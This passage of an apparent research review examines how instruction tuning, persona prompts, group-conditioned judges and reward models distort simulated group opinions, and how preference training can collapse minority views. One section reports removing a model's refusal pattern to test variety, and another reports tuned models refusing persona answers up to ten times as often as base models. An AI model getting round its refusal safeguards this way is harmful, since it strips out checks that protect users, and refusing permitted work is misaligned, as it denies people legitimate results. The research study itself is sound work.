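Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the distortion in the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. They told GPT-4o to choose between two options, giving one a 70% chance and the other 30%. At a temperature of 1, it chose the first in all 200 attempts. On some tasks of this kind, the model assigned its top option about a million times the probability of the runner-up. Getting a 70–30 split from those probabilities would require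 a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows no more than 2.

### What instruction tuning changes

GPT-4o is an instruction-tuned model, so Jang and colleagues tested whether tuning produced these lopsided probabilities. They gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions five tasks with known proportions, such as simulating a fair coin. The table shows the average total variation distance between the requested proportions and the models' choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

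| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

They then followed OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from every stage of its training. The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preference pairs, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional words and symbols, but not on instructions, did slightly better than its base model.

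In the most direct test, the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only the model. They calculated how instruction tuning had altered a base model's internal weights, then added a quarter of that change to the base model, then half, and so on up to 125%. The more they added, the further the model's choices moved from the requested proportions. This is strong evidence that instruction tuning itself causes the loss of variety. Training on human preferences isn't required, since Mistral's model lost variety after training on example answers alone.

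The base models were also unreliable, and all three did poorly on both tasks with five unequal options. Choosing options in stated proportions is also different from answering a survey. In a test with opinion questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer 50 times out of 50 for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. A real person might be just as consistent, but this consistency becomes a problem when researchers use the persona to stand for many people, because 50 people who share a few demographic traits would not all agree.

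Tuning does not seem to remove a model's knowledge of how opinions vary. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the percentages of Americans who would give each answer, its distance from the survey results was 0.22. When they pooled its answers as individual personas, the distance was 0.46. Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar difference in their three pairs of models. Their average distances from the human answers were:

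| | Answering as individuals | Estimating the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Tuning made all three models much worse at answering as individuals but made two of them better at estimating percentages. The base models were also more accurate about which groups differ most. Their distances between groups had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real distances, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

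Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations. Tuning teaches a model to behave as one character, a helpful assistant, so a tuned model may be playing an assistant who is playing a Republican, with less variety than if it played the Republican directly. Or tuning may make all of a model's output less random. They did not test which is right. It is also unclear whether the most capable models behave the same way, because their developers don't release the base versions.

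The difference between the two tasks helps explain why other researchers have found that tuning improves simulations. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets. A score of 100 meant a perfect match with people's answers, and 0 meant no better than assuming that people split evenly among the options. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the tuned versions generally beat the base versions. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, scored 27.6 with tuning and 13.3 without. But the tuned models stated percentages, while the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly, so this result is about estimating a group's answers, not simulating its members.

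Even on that task, tuning helped on questions where most people agree and hurt on questions where they don't. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects: tuned models follow the instructions better, but they also concentrate their probability on fewer answers. A benchmark made up mostly of questions people agree on would therefore hide the harm tuning does on the others.

The same tendency appears outside opinion research. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised the accuracy of six models by 3.7% on average, but increased their calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, by 13.1%. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see added another 2.7%.

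### Which opinions tuning removes

Tuning also changes which opinions a model will express. Lyman and colleagues (*Sociological Methods & Research*) compared base and tuned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. They gave each model 450 short descriptions of people who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. A third of the descriptions specified dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with only 9% of the tuned models' answers. The base models refused to answer about 2% of the time, and the tuned models refused up to ten times as often. A silicon sample built on the tuned models would therefore leave out many of the people who dislike another group.

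In a second study, the models described Democrats and Republicans in four words each, as 1,322 people had done in a survey. Compared with the people's words, the base models' were too negative and the tuned models' were too positive. The base models' words were also less extreme than people's, and tuning made them milder still. Both people and base models described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced that difference in the models. A developer may want a chat assistant to treat the parties more equally, but doing so makes the model a worse guide to what Americans think of them.

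Tuning also improved the models in some ways. They were better at stopping after four words, they mentioned demographic groups about as rarely as people did, and their words made the supposed writer's party easier to identify, as real respondents' words do. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better overall, and that researchers should test both on their own task.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that tuning can even reverse a difference between groups. They showed people and eleven models descriptions of fictional people and asked, for example, how socially close they could feel to each one. German respondents felt less close to Muslims and to people from mostly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated Syrians significantly better than Poles or Ukrainians. Weeber and colleagues attribute such results to models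 learning socially desirable answers during tuning. The tendency was strongest in instruction-tuned models and on race and gender. The models gave their own judgments rather than answering as personas. If the tendency carries over to personas, a model of a group would understate some prejudices while exaggerating other differences.

If developers' efforts to make models inoffensive were the main cause of the lost variety, removing the safeguards should restore it. Ku and colleagues tested this by finding the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and blocking it. The table shows how much of the human standard deviation each model kept, and how blocking the pattern affected its accuracy in predicting individual answers.

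| | Variation kept with safeguards | Variation kept without | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | −2.3 |

Removing the safeguards slightly increased variety in one model and reduced it in the other two. This conflicts with the idea that safety training causes the distortion. It does not conflict with the finding that instruction tuning does, because the technique removes a model's tendency to refuse but leaves the rest of its tuning in place.

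Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored in their study to show that flattening also occurs in a model whose developers had removed refusals and moralising from its training examples. But all four models in the study are chat models, so although it shows that chat models flatten groups, it can't show that the original training on web text is the cause. The comparisons with base models suggest that most of the loss comes after that training.

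### Which facts in a persona a model relies on

The last influence is the prompt. Naming someone's race or gender in a prompt implies that it matters to the answer, even when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues call this essentialising identity, or reducing it to fixed characteristics. They asked questions unrelated to race, such as how to reply to a friend who is moving to a new planet. Answering as a Black woman, GPT-4 used phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it used "Hey buddy". They worry that such portrayals make differences between groups seem innate and impossible to overcome.

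Some people use demographic personas only to get a wider range of responses, for example to find ways people might misuse a new app. Wang and colleagues found that demographic personas aren't necessary for this. Personas with random personal details, such as having a cat named George, produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models, and personality types or star signs did well in the fourth. These alternatives can help someone gather ideas, but they don't show what women or young people think.

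For that purpose, a model needs facts about the people it is simulating. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models that answered a six-question scale without any description of a person chose the middle option 60% of the time and never chose the second or fourth. Raising the temperature changed this little. When the prompt included answers from one other questionnaire, the models used all five options on nearly every question. The variety in a silicon sample thus comes mostly from differences between the descriptions, so it matters how a model uses them.

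To investigate this, Suchecki and Florès removed one of the 31 facts in each persona's description and asked GPT-5-mini the question again. For each question, they removed the fact that had contributed most to predicting the model's answers, such as caring about nature on the question about climate responsibility. On 13 of the 15 questions, the fact that had ranked second then contributed most.

In a larger experiment, they removed the top three facts at once from 1,000 personas. They either deleted the lines or replaced the values with "not recorded", to check that any change wasn't caused by a shorter prompt. The results were similar both ways. The table shows the variance of the model's answers as a fraction of the variance of people's answers to the same questions.

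| | Total variance | Explained by the facts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Top three facts deleted | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Top three marked "not recorded" | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Removing the three facts eliminated about half of the variation that came from the persona, so they clearly influenced the answers. Without them, GPT-5-mini moved towards a standard answer. The share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55% on average, and nothing in the answers indicated that information was missing. People who lack information about someone might instead spread their guesses more widely.

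GPT-5-mini also relied more heavily on the facts that remained. The 28 less important facts explained 0.184 of the variance on the same scale with the full persona, and 0.230, a quarter more, after the top three were deleted. Some reliance on the remaining facts is reasonable because people who care about nature also tend to share other values, but the 0.184 already includes what the 28 facts reveal about the missing three. If the model had averaged the answers it would give to everyone who shares those 28 facts, they would still have explained about 0.184. The increase therefore suggests that the model gives the remaining facts more weight than its own earlier answers justify.

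The effect varied greatly between questions. For life satisfaction, the top three facts were income, health and main activity, such as work or retirement. Without them, the persona explained about a tenth as much variation as before, and most of the differences between the simulated people disappeared. For whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the persona explained about a quarter more variation than before, because openness to new experiences became a strong influence. Leaving a fact out of a persona can therefore remove a real difference between people or create a new one.

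These experiments show which parts of a prompt change GPT-5-mini's answers, but not how the model produces them. The answers look as if the model had a ranked list of facts and moved to the next one when one was missing. But a model that weighed all the facts together could produce the same pattern if they overlapped in meaning, since hiding one would leave much of its content in the others. Suchecki and Florès make no claim about the model's internal workings, and they tested only one model, which they could access only through its developer's interface. To find out whether a ranked list exists, researchers would have to examine and alter the internal activity of an open model while it answers.

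## Judges and reward models that score on a group's behalf

Scores from judges and reward models are used more directly than a persona's survey answers, which researchers can pool and compare with a real survey. A website might hide any comment that a group-conditioned judge rates as very offensive to women, and a developer might train an assistant on whichever of two replies a reward model scores higher. No member of the group will have rated most of these texts, since nobody needs a model where real ratings exist. An error in a score therefore becomes a label or a reward with no human rating to check it against.

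A judge that rates every comment slightly too offensive for every group still ranks the comments correctly, although a fixed cut-off would hide too many of them. An error that depends on the group is more serious. If a judge's ratings are too high only when it answers for women, a moderator will wrongly conclude that women object to comments that men accept, and will act on that conclusion.

### How far a profile moves a judge

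Occhipinti and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in 23 open models from five families, 11 of them base models and 12 instruction-tuned. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. The researchers already had ratings of the same 7,210 texts from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education, or about six ratings per text. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each point on the scale, first without a profile and then with one, such as a line stating that the annotator is White. They scored the result against the ratings of the real people who fitted the profile:

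match = 1 − (Wasserstein distance / 4)

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so a match of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

A better match doesn't prove that a judge has learned anything about the group. For the angry Reddit comment about men who make laws on women's bodies, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without a profile put nearly all its probability on the third and fourth points of the scale. This gave a match of 0.76 with the men's ratings and 0.64 with the women's. With the corresponding profiles, the matches rose to 0.91 and 0.67. The woman profile led the model to put most of its probability on a rating that only two of the four women had chosen, but the match still improved because the model's original rating was much too high.

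Occhipinti and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They measured how far a group's average rating is from the average of all annotators, and how far the group's profile moves a model's average rating. If the profile works, the two numbers should be about equal. The table gives both numbers for offensiveness, which is rated from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

| | Real difference from the average | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
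|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black annotators rated the comments about a fifth of a step more offensive than annotators in general did. The Black profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings in the right direction, but 50% too far. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet the woman profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The error was larger when the profile combined the two traits. For Black women, the models' ratings shifted by 0.104, against a real difference of 0.061. For Black men, the shift was almost exactly right, at 0.063 against a real difference of 0.061.

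Some of this isn't specific to any group, because most profiles move ratings in the same direction. On politeness, all five profiles in the table raised the ratings given by both kinds of model, including the Asian profile, although Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average. On offensiveness, three of the five raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings, and only the White profile clearly lowered them.

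Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes whatever the two have in common and leaves the gap between the groups in the models' ratings. The next table compares that gap with the gap in people's ratings.

| | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
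| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

After the subtraction, the instruction-tuned models still exaggerate group differences on offensiveness. Their gap between Black and White annotators is 1.5 times the real one, and they show a gap between women and men where people show none. But the error on politeness for Asian annotators nearly disappears, because the Asian profile lowers ratings by about the right amount compared with the White one. In the other rows, the models get one gap almost exactly right, halve another and reverse two. A general shift therefore explains some of the errors, and these judges exaggerate consistently only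 on offensiveness.

### Which groups a profile helps

On average across the three tasks, profiles improved base models' match with every group. In instruction-tuned models, they improved the match with White people, men and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but worsened it with women, Asian people, Black people and people with graduate degrees. The match fell most for Black annotators, by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, it fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, equivalent to another 30% of the ratings being off by one step, and by 0.087 for Black women. No minority profile worsened the match on politeness.

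A general shift in ratings may explain much of this result, without base models understanding minority groups or instruction tuning destroying that understanding. Without a profile, base models rate the comments as too offensive, and most profiles lower their ratings, so the match improves for nearly every group. Profiles tend to raise instruction-tuned models' ratings, moving them away from people's. Across models and profiles, the more the offensiveness ratings rose, the worse the change in match tended to be (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models' average rating was 0.38 and people's was 0.58, so raising the ratings usually improved the match, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group really differed. However, the base models almost exactly reproduced the gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness, which a general shift cannot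 explain.

Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped small models. Rewording the prompt didn't remove the harm. Lutz and colleagues found that presenting a persona as an interview reduced stereotyping in self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of real groups. But when Occhipinti and colleagues used an interview format with their judges, the profiles made instruction-tuned models worse for all 16 groups. A prompt that improves a persona's answers may therefore make its ratings less accurate.

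Even without the profile, instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.047 on average. The gap shrank but persisted in every model when the researchers kept only one rating per group for each text, so that no group benefited from having more annotators. In base models, the same check removed most of the gap.

The study covers three tasks in English, and many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers resampled the annotators to account for this, the loss for Black annotators remained clearly above zero. The real differences between groups are small, though. An error of a few hundredths of the scale would matter much more to a moderation system with a strict cut-off than to someone who wants a rough ranking.

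### Estimating a group's average instead

A judge can estimate what a group as a whole would say instead of answering as one of its members. Instruction-tuned models did better with survey questions when they estimated the group's answers. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for using models this way in *From Fallback to Frontline*. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 members of a particular group had marked whether it was toxic. The researchers then asked models and other people what percentage of that group would find the comment toxic.

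A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the true percentage than a single person's estimate, even when the person belonged to the group. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging the direct judgments of three to five women. The reason is partly statistical. One woman's own judgment is a yes or a no, which says little about the percentage of women who would agree with her. If the true share is p, then

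expected squared error of the average of k judgments = p × (1 − p) / k

A model's estimate has its own errors, but it doesn't depend on which woman happened to answer. When a researcher can afford only one or two annotators from a group, the model's estimate may well be the better choice.

Three to five judgments is a low standard, however. For a comment that 60% of women would call toxic, the formula gives a typical error of 22 to 28 percentage points. An estimate with that much error can be far too rough to show how women differ from men. Amin and colleagues also tested how well models pick up what sets a group apart, separately from general skill at judging toxicity, and found conditions in which people still do better. They expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups because the training text contains less about them. Letting a model reason before answering could also make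 its estimates worse, because it drifted from estimating people's opinions towards applying a rule about what counts as toxic.

### Whose opinions reward models match

A reward model gives a number, and one has to convert its numbers into opinions before comparing them with people's. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links the scores of two replies to the share of people who prefer the first:

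share preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If 60% of group A prefer a reply that supports a policy to one that opposes it, a perfect reward model for A scores the supportive reply 0.41 higher. The size of this difference reflects how divided the group is. Using only the order of the scores loses that information.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford, extended this to survey questions. The reward model scores each possible answer. An answer's share is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each answer's score. Elle did this for seven open reward models, using 493 Pew questions answered by people from 60 American groups and a second dataset of conversations between people from around the world and chat assistants.

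How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model it was. On the second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But models tended to match the same groups best whether their overall match was good or bad, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On the Pew questions, they most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low.

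The conversion from scores to opinions makes these rankings hard to interpret. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five would leave the replies in the same order, but it would turn A's 60–40 split into 88–12. A reward model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly even splits, so it will look most like the groups whose opinions are most divided. This could explain some of the consistency between models, rather than a shared tendency to favor Southerners' opinions. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their judges for the same problem by also comparing only the most likely rating with the most common human rating.

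Elle then tried three ways of naming a group in the prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member, and a question and answer about the trait that defines the group. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively). Most of the models matched a group better when the prompt did not name it, so adding "answer as a woman" to the prompt doesn't make these reward models score responses as women would.

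The study also tested which texts earn the highest reward. In one dataset, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that one of them confessed. Two of the seven models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, and one of those never scored "unknown" highest. In another dataset, StereoSet, each model scores a stereotypical sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. UltraRM favored the stereotypical sentences for every kind of group, while three other models favored each of the three options about equally often. Those three aren't free of stereotypes in any useful sense, because they favored irrelevant sentences as often as sensible ones.

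### Newer reward models

Elle collected most of these data in 2024, and later tests cover more models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports StereoSet results for 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly preferred sentences with gender stereotypes, twelve preferred sentences with stereotypes about occupations, and none preferred sentences that contradict the stereotype in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the sentence that contradicts it.

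An overall score can hide opposite biases on different topics. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. But it scored the stereotype higher in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, and lower in 57% of those about race and 60% of those about religion.

Models with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes but no better at avoiding gender stereotypes. Results on one test of gender bias also don't predict results on another. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations, yet it chose the gender stereotype in two-thirds of StereoSet's pairs. Reward models for image generators seem to have a related problem. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026),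 their scores differ by race and gender, and the largest differences involve occupations.

These tests measure which sentences earn more reward, not what women or Muslims would prefer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, instead changed the person mentioned in the prompt. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, on requests where neither should affect the answer, and scored identical replies under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2. The replies earned more reward when the prompt described a white or male person, especially if a model had originally written them for that version.

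The first half of that result is less harmful than the second. The training method that Demir and colleagues used compares replies to the same prompt, so a bonus that every reply to a prompt about a man receives cancels out. The second half doesn't cancel, because the reward model's ranking of two replies depends on whom the prompt mentions. It might score a warm reply higher for a woman and a direct list higher for a man who asked the same thing. Elle's finding that naming a group has little effect doesn't contradict this, because a label can change the scores without bringing them any closer to what the group thinks.

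The same reasoning weakens the evidence on dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score the same correct answers to problems written in standard American English and in African American English. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small. Every model favoured one dialect on some kinds of problem and the other dialect on the rest, so the results don't show a consistent penalty for African American English. Much of the difference might also cancel in training, because the scores being compared come from two different prompts.

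### What a group label can add

A reward model built around a group label also depends on how well the label predicts people's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, and Occhipinti and colleagues later took their three tasks from the same datasets. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number identifying the annotator.

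When the researchers tested the model on new texts rated by the same people, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number did not improve them further. When they tested the model on people it had not seen in training, demographics made almost no difference.

The two results conflict only if the model had learned how groups rate texts. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recognise individuals instead. Of the 262 people who rated offensiveness, 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his profile was enough to identify him. When they compared people with unique profiles to people with common ones, they found that nearly all the improvement came from the unique profiles.

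This doesn't prove that groups have no typical opinions. The study scored only the most likely rating, so it would miss a real difference too small to change that rating. But even a perfect group label usually can't improve a prediction much. In the earlier example of groups A and B, membership accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers, despite a 15-point gap.

Earlier studies disagree about how useful demographics are. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that adding demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding raters' identifying numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models might explain the difference. Their own annotators were all American, and they tested only four traits, so a trait more closely related to the subject of the text might predict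 ratings better. Other research they cite found the strongest effects when the trait matches the subject, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

A developer who tests a group's reward model on the people who supplied its training data may see a clear benefit from the group label even if the model has only memorised those individuals' preferences. Testing on new members of the group would reveal this. The risk is greatest for small groups, where a model labelled with the group's name may reproduce the tastes of the one or two members who took part.

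## What happens when a model is trained on a group's predicted preferences

An assistant trained on a group's predicted preferences can end up more one-sided than the group itself. To train an assistant this way, a developer collects the group's opinions or simulates them with personas, then turns them into labels that state which of two replies the group prefers. The developer fits a reward model to the labels and trains the assistant to give replies that score well. If a group-conditioned judge supplies the labels, they will include its rating errors. But even accurate labels can make the assistant more one-sided than the group, as the example of groups A and B shows.

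### How labels can remove a minority

Suppose that 100 members of each group choose between a reply that supports the policy and one that opposes it, and that everyone chooses the reply they agree with. Sixty members of A and 45 members of B choose the supportive reply, so the labels preserve the disagreement within each group.

The labels lose some of the disagreement within the group if the developer keeps only the majority verdict of several raters, as is common. They lose all of it if the developer marks the group's most common answer as preferred in every pair, as Zhao and colleagues did. The table shows the share of labels that favour the supportive reply.

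| | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per person | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Majority of five random members | 68.3% | 40.7% | 27.6 |
| Most common answer every time | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Once all of A's labels favour support, no later step can recover the other 40%, because majorities of 51% and 99% produce the same labels.

Labels from simulated people can fall anywhere in this range, depending on how much the simulated answers vary. Collecting more labels from the same persona may not help, because a tuned model often gives the same answer every time it simulates that persona, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

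Experiments with real people's ratings suggest that how developers handle disagreement among raters affects the final model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, and members of the same group often disagreed with each other. Agreement about toxicity within groups was 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

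Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' replies about 53% more than training on only the majority verdict. Some of the benefit may come from having more training examples, since a majority vote leaves only one verdict per reply. Toxicity is also a poor measure of whether a model expresses a group's range of opinion.

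### What a reward model learns from the labels

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model whose scores for two replies differ by d predicts that a share 1 / (1 + e^−d) of people prefer the first. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the labels as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising log loss. As with text prediction, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals p, the share of labels that favour the supportive reply. Solving for d gives

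d = ln(p / (1 − p))

For A, this is ln(0.60/0.40), or ln 1.5, the difference of 0.41 given earlier. For B, the supportive reply should score 0.20 lower than the opposing one. With enough accurate labels this step need not distort anything. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that a perfect fit recovers the true scores, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model with a reward model based on people's choices.)

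If every label favours support, p is 1 and the loss becomes ln(1 + e^−d). The loss is 0.31 when d is 1, 0.007 when d is 5 and 0.00005 when d is 10. It keeps falling as d grows but never reaches zero, so no finite value of d minimises it. In practice, the difference in scores depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for extreme scores, neither of which reflects how divided the group is.

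### How training multiplies a difference in scores

In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the assistant as it was before this step. Without that restriction, the assistant could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. The usual objective is

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

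where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved, and β (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalises the move.

Suppose that the assistant can give only two replies. Let q₀ be the probability of the supportive reply before training and q the probability afterwards. If the opposing reply scores 0 and the supportive one scores d, the objective is

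q × d − β × [q × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

Setting the slope to zero gives the best possible q:

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × e^(d/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the supportive reply by e^(d/β). If the reward model is perfectly accurate, e^d equals the odds in the group, p/(1 − p), which are 1.5 for A and 0.82 for B. The multiplier is then those odds raised to the power 1/β.

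The table shows the result for a reference model that gives each reply half the time.

| β | Support from A's model | Support from B's model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 47.5% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 40.1% | 29.1 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 11.9% | 86.4 |

With a β of 1, the trained models reproduce the groups exactly. With a β of 0.1, they raise the groups' odds to the tenth power, and the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to about 86. Most of the disagreement within group A also disappears, as the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.017. Both distortions occur even though the labels and the reward model are perfect.

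This happens because the objective rewards a high average score, and a model scores highest by always giving the more popular reply. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one reply and there is no penalty, the highest-scoring assistant gives that reply 100% of the time. The penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the less popular reply in use.

Zhao and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which is not unusual. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The formula also describes an assistant trained until the objective is fully optimized, and developers often stop well before that.

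Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. DPO scores a reply as β × ln(probability after training / probability before) and fits those scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The best possible result is the same as with a reward model, so the table applies to DPO too. If all the labels favour one side, the assistant's probability of taking the other side keeps falling as long as training continues.

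*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this as overfitting to preferences that never vary. It also describes an alternative, identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed difference between the two replies instead of an unlimited one. But with the paper's version of the formula and a β of 0.1, an assistant that started out equally likely to give either reply would end up favoring one by about 22,000 to 1, so the fixed limit does little for a minority whose preferences are already missing from the labels.

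### Why an accurate reward model does not prevent collapse

A real reference model is rarely equally likely to support or oppose the policy at the start. Suppose it supports the policy 90% of the time, perhaps because of its earlier training. With a β of 1 and perfect scores, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of 9 by each group's odds.

| Support in the reference model | Support from A's model | Support from B's model | Gap, in points |
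|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 88.0% | 5.1 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.6 |

Most members of B oppose the policy, but B's model supports it 88% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model practically never gives one of the replies, so the trained model practically never gives it either, regardless of how many people prefer it. Making the reward model more accurate doesn't help, because its scores only multiply the reference model's odds.

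Xiao and colleagues also show that the problem remains if developers replace the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but it can't eliminate it, because the target itself is wrong. They propose a different penalty called preference matching.

Raheja and Pochhi use "preference collapse" more loosely, for what happens when there is no penalty and the assistant always gives the highest-scoring reply. The distinction matters because a small β widens the gap between groups, whereas a lopsided reference model pulls both groups' models towards the same answer. If the reference model supported the policy 90% of the time and β were 0.1, A's model would support it 99.8% of the time and B's 54.7%, so the gap would be about 45 points instead of 86.

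To test whether collapse occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, write two replies to each of many prompts. The models often gave one reply almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length explains much of this. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one.

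This is weak evidence about opinions, because a short reply and a long one may take the same side, and many differently worded replies can express the same view. A group's opinion is better measured by the total probability of all the replies on each side, which may be much less lopsided than the probabilities of two particular texts. The formula applies to those totals if every reply on the same side gets the same score.

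### What training on the most common answer does

The growth from 15 points to 86 is a mathematical result, and the main training experiments with real survey data have not tested it directly. Researchers could test it by training a separate model on each group's labels, collecting many replies from each model, and comparing the share of replies taking each side with the survey. Zhao and colleagues measured only the stance each model favours most. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far apart models for different countries end up, but not how varied each model's replies are.

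Zhao and colleagues adapted four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income and marital status. They used 1,065 survey questions for training and another 265 for testing. They compared DPO with two simpler methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred replies without using the others. The other was a prompt stating which group the model's user belongs to.

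The table covers test questions where two groups' most common answers differ. It shows how often a group's own model gave that group's most common answer, and how often another group's model did.

| | Group's own model | Another group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 |

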